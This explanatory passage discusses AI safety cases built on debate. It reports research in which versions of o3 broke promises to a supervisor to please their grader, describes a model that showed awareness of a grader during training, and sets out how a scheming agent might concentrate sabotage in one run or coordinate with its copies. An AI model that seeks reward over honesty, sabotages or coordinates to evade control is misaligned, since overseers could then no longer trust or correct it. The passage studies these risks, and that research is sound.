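Copies of one model can fail together unintentionally. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), models that discussed their answers became more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong one. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports more favorable results for groups of three copies. In one set of tests, discussion corrected 804 wrong majorities and turned 251 correct majorities into wrong ones. Both papers study multi-agent debate, in which no model is rewarded for opposing the others.

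Using models from different families should help, though among trading models it reduced but did not eliminate shared errors. It is also poorly suited to prover-estimator debate, which requires two very similar AIs.

### Pleasing the grader

Even if the judge is always right and training reaches the equilibrium, the model might still care only about the verdict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. During training, such a model can look exactly like one that wants to do what its developers intend.

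To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

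The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on what it had learned about the grader's rewards. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, while other preferences changed comparatively little.

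The invented beliefs may have had side effects, since both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before. The results also cover only coding tasks and a model without safety training. But signs of the same tendency appear elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

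None of this training used debate. But a debater's reward is the judge's verdict, so debate gives a model at least as much incentive to reason about its grader. With a better judge, the answer that pleases the judge is more often the right one, but the verdict can't show whether the model is trying to be right or to please the judge. The difference may appear only when the model predicts that nobody is judging.

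Buhl and colleagues' response is to keep using debates to assess the agent's actions throughout deployment, and to retrain it regularly on the verdicts. A separate copy also debates each finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. A reward-seeking agent would then still have a reason to be correct. The evidence for this step is an argument about incentives, which assumes that the agent believes the debates count and that nothing it does before the next retraining can cause great harm.

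### How many errors are too many?

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and 1% are wrong, or about ten per run. If effective sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions in one run, independent errors would almost never produce that many. But an average of 1% over 100 runs allows 1,000 errors in total, and a scheming agent could concentrate 50 of them in one run.

The safety case therefore requires each run to be isolated from the others. Resetting the datacentre helps, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that runs of the same model might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do. The argument fails completely when a single action could be disastrous. For such cases, they tentatively suggest using debates to assess several candidate actions before the agent carries one out.

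Errors can also accumulate without any scheming. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments by accident. Much of this research has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. A post with the same title adds that debate may not help because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as tests that all ran in the same faulty simulation. Three of the four people who wrote the safety case also worked on the later paper, which warns about the kind of research they had hoped to entrust to the agent.
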